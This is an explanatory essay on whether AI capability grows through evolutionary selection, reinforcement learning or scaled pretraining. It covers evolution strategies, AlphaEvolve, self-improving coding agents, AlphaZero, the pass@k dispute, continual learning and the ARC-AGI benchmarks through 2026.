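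Many researchers expected evolution strategies to fail on networks with billions of parameters. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used them to fine-tune pretrained language models, testing only 30 altered copies of a model in each round. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from about 10% to about 60%, while the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods reached about 32%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the scores were about 67% with evolution strategies and about 55% with reinforcement learning.

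The result is surprising, but it depends on pretraining. A pretrained model may already be so close to solving the puzzles that many random changes improve it, which would not be true of a network with random parameters. Countdown is also only one kind of puzzle, and RL results can change a great deal with tuning. *Evolutionary Strategies Lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a smaller difference on mathematics and reasoning, where evolution strategies came close to RL with similar computation. But evolution strategies made the models lose more of their earlier abilities, a serious drawback for continual learning, which advocates of the lifetime strand care about most.

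In another 2025 project, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues made each round about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters by using noise that takes less computation. They also pretrained a small language model without gradients, using only whole-number arithmetic. This shows that evolution strategies can do some pretraining, but not that they can match gradient descent at the model sizes used in practice.

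### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes to a computer program nearly always break it or do nothing. A language model trained on a lot of code can generate changes that are much more likely to work. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is the best-known system that combines such a model with selection. It prompts Gemini models with earlier programs and their scores to generate improved versions. Software runs and scores each new program, and a database keeps a varied set of good ones for later prompts.

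AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing resources. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer for about 75% and improved on it for about 20%.

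AlphaEvolve's developers removed one component at a time to measure how much each contributed. One version had no evolution, so the language model kept receiving the original program instead of building on its own best attempts. Another version used only a small language model. Both did worse on matrix multiplication and on a geometry problem about how many spheres can touch a central one, so selection and the quality of the language model both mattered on these problems. The developers did not test random edits in place of a language model, but AlphaEvolve can be partly compared with FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, which used weaker models and needed millions of suggestions rather than thousands.

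The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies selection to the software around a language model. It starts with a coding agent that can edit its own code, including the code it uses to make further edits. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and stores the working ones in an archive, where any of them can produce descendants. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

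Two ablations help explain the gains. In one, the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive. In the other, the agent that wrote the edits never changed. Both finished well below 50% on SWE-bench, so keeping weaker versions that might later lead to better ones helped, and so did improving the editing agent. The language model's parameters stayed frozen. Many of the improvements were better tools and procedures, such as making several attempts and comparing them, and these also helped when the researchers substituted other language models.

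Other evidence suggests that the evolutionary part matters less than these ablations imply. *Simple Baselines Are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared such systems with much simpler methods, including asking a language model for many independent solutions and keeping the best. The simpler methods matched or beat the evolutionary systems on mathematical bounds, agent design and machine-learning competitions. For the mathematical problems, how people framed the problem and what knowledge they put in the prompt mattered more than the evolutionary procedure. Keeping the best of many independent solutions is still a form of selection, but without the inheritance that lets evolution build on earlier successes.

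*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) goes further toward lifetime learning. Its system searches for a solution to one problem while RL keeps adjusting the language model's parameters, so the model learns from its own failed attempts. With an open model, it improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers. The system combines a pretrained network, selection among solutions and learning from experience, but the model learns to solve only a single problem and does not gain a lasting general skill.

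All of these hybrids need a program that can score the answers, as Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had to recognise success. They also start with a model trained on an enormous amount of human-written code. No system that evolved without a pretrained model has come close to general competence.

That record counts less against selection because no one has tried selection with an amount of computation comparable to that used to train large language models. POET's 12-day run used about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, assuming a generous 10^11 FLOP per second per core. Grok 4's training used about six million times as much, and the estimate for repeating natural evolution is far higher still.

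## Learning from experience and from little data

Systems that learn from their own experience have a stronger record than systems that evolved, because some of them have beaten the best human players at difficult games. Silver and Sutton cite this record to argue that imitation limits a system to roughly what people already know. They add that developers have nearly run out of human data good enough to improve a strong system. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because an agent reaches new situations as it improves, and these provide new data.

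They give the example of a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by the will of spirits. A system trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People got from one explanation to the next by running experiments and correcting their ideas, so a system that only absorbed existing text would have kept the errors in that text.

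This is convincing for facts that nobody has observed yet, but less so for skill, because a model can become more skilled than the people it imitates. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to imitate chess games between players rated below 1,000, and the resulting model played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the most popular move in each position avoids many of them. The effect disappeared when the training games included players rated up to 1,500. The improvement from imitation is probably not enough to get from amateur games to a world champion's level.

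### Learning Go without human games

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone. Its network took in a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through about 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network first suggested, so DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which in turn improved later searches.

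AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network with the same architecture on expert human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero played better Go within a day. The comparison supports Silver and Sutton's claim unusually clearly, because the two networks differed mainly in where their data came from.

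AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28 and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, but AlphaZero also won a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, with 155 wins and 6 losses. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and RL, calls it surprising that a single architecture could play all three games. Although the learning method was general, each game needed its own network, trained from scratch, and the chess network couldn't play Go.

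Board games suit this method unusually well. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate millions of games quickly and look ahead without error. Every game ends with a clear result. The opponent is a copy of the learner, so the learner wins about half its games at every stage and always has both successes and failures to learn from. A system learning to run a hospital would have none of these advantages. Silver and Sutton accept that such agents never moved from closed simulations to open-ended reality, and say this is why researchers turned to human data. DeepMind's later system MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so its search did not need the rules, but it still needed a game to practise in.

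Self-play also leaves gaps in what a program learns. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by getting it to lose a large ring of stones, and a strong amateur learned to use the same strategy.

### Reinforcement learning on a language model

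In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained language model with 671 billion parameters. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero saw no worked solutions during RL. Simple programs rewarded it for correct answers and for using the right format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers took the model's most common answer from many attempts. DeepSeek's final model, R1, scored 79.8%, which the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports as above the average for human competitors.

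The "Zero" in the name invites a comparison with AlphaZero, but R1-Zero started from a model that had already read 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly human text. It also learns in a way that can stall. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, a program scores each one 1 or 0, and training uses this formula:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

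Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A language model can fail at a hard problem every time, whereas AlphaZero always had an opponent it could sometimes beat.

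### The pass@k dispute

This weakness raises the question of whether RL gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Researchers often try to answer this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem is independent and succeeds with probability p, the model's chance of solving the problem at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

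For example, suppose a base model (one that has had pretraining but no RL) has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After RL, its chance rises to 80% on six of them and falls to zero on the other four.

| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

RL has made this model far more useful, but the base model could solve more of the problems.

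Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with the same models after reinforcement learning (RL), using problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

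Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained the reasoning that RL seemed to teach. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised scores however many attempts the model was given. The researchers acknowledged that RL might do more with better exploration or longer interaction with an environment.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can succeed by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL outperformed its base model at every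 number of attempts up to 1,024.

But guessing can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the base models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in one set and 5 of 6 in another. They found the same pattern in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

Other comparisons are too small to be conclusive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a Qwen model's score for one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its score for 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 correct answers out of 30, so the fall may come from a single problem. In RL's favor, *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained by RL to find information did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. However, the base models in Yue's experiments often needed more than sixteen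 attempts to catch up.

### What would count as a new ability

RL teaches a language model something new if it leads to solutions that the base model couldn't have found in a feasible number of attempts. A stricter standard would require answers that the base model couldn't have written even in principle, but there are none, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. By that standard AlphaZero learned nothing new either, because its untrained network could have played any legal move. Yet if there are about 30 legal moves in each position, random play has about a 1 in 10^59 chance of producing a particular sequence of 40 moves.

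Strengthening an existing ability is hard to distinguish from adding a new one when a task takes many steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 170,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed about 60% of the time. RL has only strengthened steps the model could already do, but it would be odd to deny that the model has gained an ability.

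*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) measures how often a model produces complete solutions before RL begins, and whether it can carry out each step separately. If the model already produces complete solutions, RL can make them more frequent. If it can do the steps but not combine them, RL may teach it to combine them. If it can't do the steps, it probably needs other training first.

Good evidence that reinforcement learning created an ability would be a set of problems that the base model never solves in thousands of attempts but the trained model solves often and with sound reasoning. The solutions must not have come from a teacher or the reward itself, and the skill should carry over to new problems. The number of attempts matters because zero successes in 1,000 attempts shows only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%.

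The best evidence so far comes from models that combine old skills in new ways. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models a set of rules for transforming strings of letters, then used RL to train them to apply one rule after another. The models could then apply combinations they had not seen, including longer ones than any in training. The skill also transferred to a different task whose separate steps the models already knew. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce these results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) similarly found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on the number puzzle Countdown learned to solve puzzles with new structures.

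New combinations of skills could matter a great deal, because 100 skills used in chains of three make a million possible tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on chains of three from 40% to 69%. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 70% without that practice, so the practice helped about as much as making the model 3.5 times larger.

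But RL doesn't always teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Qu also found that small models able to do every step reliably could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for RL to start working.

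In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested directly whether RL produces new strategies. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, working backwards or using either method at random, then used RL on longer puzzles. Models trained on one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. Those trained on both learned which to use for each puzzle and reached at least 95%. RL never produced a method that the models had not already learned, though models this small may be unlikely to develop one.

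In two other experiments, trained models surpassed the base model with outside help. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave models about 20 worked solutions from a teacher to problems at or just beyond the limit of what the models could solve. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Some of this improvement may be distillation from the teacher.

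Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the exact words earned a reward, a model that already produced them 3.5% of the time learned the quotation, but one that produced them 0.5% of the time did not. When near misses also earned a reward, even models with almost no chance of producing the quotation learned it. But measuring how close an output is to the right answer requires knowing that answer, so nobody has such a reward for an unsolved problem.

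The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to a model partway through pretraining, and its scores improved whether it was given one attempt or 32. When the same model was first trained on worked solutions, RL mainly made it more reliable. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the number of attempts needed to improve substantially on the base model grows exponentially in the worst case.

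These results only partly fit Silver and Sutton's thesis. RL can teach a language model things that were not in its pretraining text, especially new combinations of skills, but it has relied heavily on pretraining to make the first successes possible. Most of the experiments used models with no more than 32 billion parameters and short periods of RL, so they can't show what RL does at the largest scale.

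### How much practice people and machines need

Learning from experience is less attractive if it takes an enormous amount of experience. AlphaZero played about 44 million games to learn chess, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. Language models also need enormous amounts of text. By common estimates, a child hears a few million words a year, or less than 100 million by age 13. Chinchilla trained on roughly a trillion words, about 10,000 times as many. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times a child's total.

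The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. The first year's winners did better on several language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. They learned grammar especially well, and could usually tell a grammatical sentence from a similar ungrammatical one. Most entries did little better than guessing on a test of basic world knowledge that the organisers added in 2024.

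The number of words a child encounters therefore seems to be enough for a network to learn much of grammar, but not what the sentences are about. The competition gives some support to both hypotheses. Better architectures and training methods produced much of the improvement, so size was not the only thing that mattered. But in 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher, even though the amount of text was fixed. Many of the best early models reread their text far more often than a child hears the same conversation. In 2025 the organisers limited entries to ten passes through the text.

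Children also learn from what they see. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 2 million bytes per second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes in total. That is slightly more than Llama 3's training text. But children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, so vision can't explain all of the difference.

A reporter for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation. At 30 miles per hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads. That ratio overstates how much more practice the cars needed, because they could drive well long before they reached 200 million miles. Waymo's own study of its first 57 million miles without a driver reported 85% fewer crashes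 with serious injuries than human drivers have. A new driver also starts with about 90,000 waking hours of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, so the 50 hours are more like fine-tuning a pretrained model than learning from nothing.

### What people already know

Evolution supplied some of the driver's preparation by shaping part of the brain's structure. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. A fair comparison would therefore use a task where human preparation doesn't help.

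Rachit Dubey and colleagues came close to this in 2018 with a simple video game. People finished the original version in about two minutes, while an RL program needed about 37 hours of play. The researchers then redrew the ladders, enemies and keys to look unfamiliar, and changed other features people take for granted, such as the effect of gravity. People now needed more than 20 minutes, but the changes made little difference to the program.

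Prior knowledge explained a tenfold difference in speed, but people were still about a hundred times faster than the program. Some of this advantage may come from knowledge that the changes didn't remove, such as the expectation that a game has a goal. The experiment also can't separate what evolution supplied from what the players had learned since birth. If selection supplied much of this knowledge, pretraining has to provide an equivalent, and text may not contain all of it.

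### Learning within the prompt

Pretraining gives a model some ability to learn from little data, including the ability to learn a new task from a prompt. Suppose a web page lists English words with their French translations. A model that works out the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest more accurately, so gradient descent favours parameters that let the model learn from earlier text. Slow training thus produces a faster learner, much as natural selection produced animals that can learn.

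In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of input-output pairs, generating each sequence from a different random linear function. Given examples from a new function in the prompt, the trained network predicted outputs for new inputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for the problem. Its parameters did not change, so it must have carried out something like a learning procedure while processing the prompt.

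In 2024, Google put a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompt. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit in such tests came from the translated sentences rather than the grammatical explanations, which weakens the comparison with a person learning from a textbook.

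In-context learning is the best evidence that scaled prediction can itself produce a kind of adaptation. It weakens the claim that a system must change its parameters to learn anything new. But what the model learns is lost when the prompt is gone, unless someone saves it as notes. A prompt also has limited room, so an employee's years of experience would be hard to fit into one. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that combining skills depends on whether the model recognises which examples belong to which step.

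### Updating a model after deployment

The obvious alternative, continuing to train the model as it works, often causes catastrophic forgetting, a problem researchers have known about since the 1980s. A network stores many skills in the same parameters, and gradient descent changes those parameters to fit the latest data, even when this damages other skills. For example, a model that trains only on a company's legal documents may become worse at arithmetic.

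Mixing old data with the new prevents much of the damage. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training models of up to 10 billion parameters on hundreds of billions of new tokens. When about 5% of the data came from the original training text and they carefully adjusted the size of the updates, the models matched ones retrained on all the data, using much less compute. This supports Gwern's view that large models can continue learning with ordinary methods. But these models learned from huge batches of text, whereas Sutton and Javed want an agent to learn from single events as they happen.

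Another approach is to change fewer parameters. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with standard training, but its score on older questions fell by 11% instead of 89%. This is substantial progress on forgetting, but learning a list of facts is much easier than learning a job.

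RL may also cause less forgetting than training on worked solutions. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that when both methods did equally well on a new task, RL preserved more of the model's old skills, because it found solutions closer to the model's existing behaviour. RL's dependence on the base model limits what it can teach, but may also help the model keep what it already knows.

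Besides remembering old tasks, a network has to stay able to learn new ones. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence, each with a new pair of categories. With standard methods, accuracy fell from as much as 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. The researchers largely prevented the decline by repeatedly replacing a small number of the least useful units with new random ones. They concluded that gradient descent needs continual random variation to keep learning. The networks were small, and language models may not lose their ability to learn as quickly. But if the result holds for them, continual learning will need a little variation and selection inside each network.

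## Tests on unfamiliar tasks

A model with frozen parameters can learn a new task from its prompt. Researchers who argue about how far this ability goes cite ARC-AGI more than any other test. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Programs had become superhuman at games such as Go by practising them, so he wanted problems that a system couldn't prepare for. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker must work out from only a few examples.

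### The puzzles and the games

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This takes only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another.

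ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A puzzle may require several steps in order, or treat shapes as symbols. For example, a small key in one corner may determine the colour of everything else. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in the first version and 300 seconds in the second. The foundation, which Chollet runs with Mike Knoop and others, tested the second set on over 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve every puzzle.

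In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The player gets no instructions, not even on how to win. In one game, clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts, and the player has to discover which cells do this and what completes the level. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

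Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, and a typical person would score lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

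The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI needed:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning steps don't count as actions. Using fewer actions than people can raise a level's score to at most 115%. Later levels count for more, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%.

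This rule makes low scores hard to interpret. An AI that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as people would score about 8%. An AI that played efficiently but rarely got past the second level might get about the same score.

### From nearly 0% to nearly 100%

Larger pretrained models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Specialised programs did much better. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written steps, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports a best score of 55.5% by the end of that year's contest. One successful method was test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. But *ARC Prize 2024* also notes that brute-force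 search could have reached 49% as early as 2020, so almost half the puzzles were a poor test of intelligence.

OpenAI used RL to train o3 to reason at length before answering. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored only 3.0% in May 2025. In results that ARC Prize published that June, Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6%, while Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which answered without long reasoning, both scored 0.0%. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified an ARC-AGI-2 score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

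| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
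| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from games that the foundation keeps private. The best score reported at release was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation initially compared models with the second-best of ten players, but switched to the median in April.

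The third version lasted less than six months. In July, the newsletter writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Sol's 7.8% was about 20 times the score of the model it replaced, and that if the trend continued, a model would score near the top by the end of the year. This happened slightly sooner than projected.

### What the two Astra scores measure

Astra's two scores come from the same model with different memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it summarises the history when it gets too long.

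OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI fixed both problems, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

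ARC Prize had a good reason to be wary of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. A harness like this can contain its designers' ideas about how to play, so its score partly measures their intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet told OpenAI such custom harnesses are off limits but general settings available to every customer are fair. This seems the right place to draw the line, since the Provider Adapter supplies no hints about the games and only preserves what the model worked out for itself.

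Comparing Sol and Astra helps separate the model's contribution from the memory's:

| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Better memory added 37 points to Astra's score. Replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points when both had only their notes, and probably more than 60 when both had good memory. Sol scored 38.3% with good memory on the public games, and would probably have scored lower on the private ones, which are harder. We can't divide the 99.9% between model and memory, because remembering its ideas helps a model only if they are good. But memory alone doesn't explain the result, because Sol also had good memory and scored much lower.

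The title of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only half right, but the article's complaint about the publicity is fair. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like figure was 62.7%.

TNW also points to a run in which OpenAI's setting for reasoning effort was "none". Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness. The full results, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, contain something odder:

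| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, low reasoning effort produced worse results than no hidden reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model with hidden reasoning switched off reasons in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that reasoning is hidden instead and is lost after each move. If this is right, the Standard score depends heavily on how well a model takes notes.

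ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but it is an odd handicap in a comparison with people, who can remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions in which the human testers played.

With it, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need far more exploration than a person. Neither harness changes the model's parameters, so this is strong further evidence that a frozen model can learn something new. It is much weaker evidence about learning a job over months, since the median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes.

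### Scale, or something added to it?

A supporter of scale can say that training on more data with more computation eventually produced a general ability to adapt. Nobody had to design a component for solving puzzles, and general models overtook systems built specially for the test, much as Sutton's bitter lesson would lead us to expect.

The history of ARC-AGI-2 fits this fairly well. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the refinement loop the main theme of 2025. In this loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and improves it. Some of these loops were evolutionary. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed a refinement system built around Gemini 3 Pro at 54%, for about $30 a puzzle. The best unaided model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle. By July 2026, unaided models scored above 90%. Selection outside the model gave a temporary advantage, though the newer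 models may carry out a similar loop within their own reasoning.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes the opposite view, that scale failed until developers added something else. It attributes the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 to reasoning at test time, and reports that the newest models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* also mentions competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining, although these were trained specifically for the puzzles.

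This record is evidence against the strong version of the scale hypothesis, that pretraining is enough. Pretrained models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024 but gained only five points. This doesn't establish that selection or lifetime learning was the missing ingredient, because developers added RL, which both sides can cite as support.

*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 needed about $200 a puzzle to reach 75% on ARC-AGI-1, and that Gemini 3 Pro did it for $0.49 11 months later. Cheaper chips can't account for a 400-fold fall in that time, and good scores should have remained expensive if the models worked by trying vast numbers of possibilities. Training must have supplied much of what o3 had to search for, whether as better general reasoning or as practice on similar puzzles.

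Astra's costs are also evidence against brute force. The run at maximum effort was the cheapest on both harnesses, presumably because a model that reasons more about each move finishes in fewer moves. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For the maze game, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. This was search, but Astra chose the method and wrote the program itself, which makes it harder to argue that engineers must add search to a trained model.

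Astra is still expensive compared with people. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 each. The human testers received around $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

The score leaves out a larger input, the training that came before the game. Chollet's formula for intelligence divides skill by both prior knowledge and new experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions within the game. Astra needed fewer actions than people after vastly more training. This shows that it learns efficiently once trained, but is little evidence of whether its whole learning process, including training, is as efficient as a person's from childhood.

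### Practice on similar puzzles

Karpathy's complaint that laboratories train models on tasks close to the benchmarks applies to ARC-AGI too. OpenAI used ARC-AGI-1's public training set to train the version of o3 that made the breakthrough. The foundation describes how a developer could go much further by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would leave few kinds of puzzle the model hadn't met.

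The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, on purpose or by accident. Its best evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. So the model had learned from ARC-AGI material, but this doesn't show how much the material helped.

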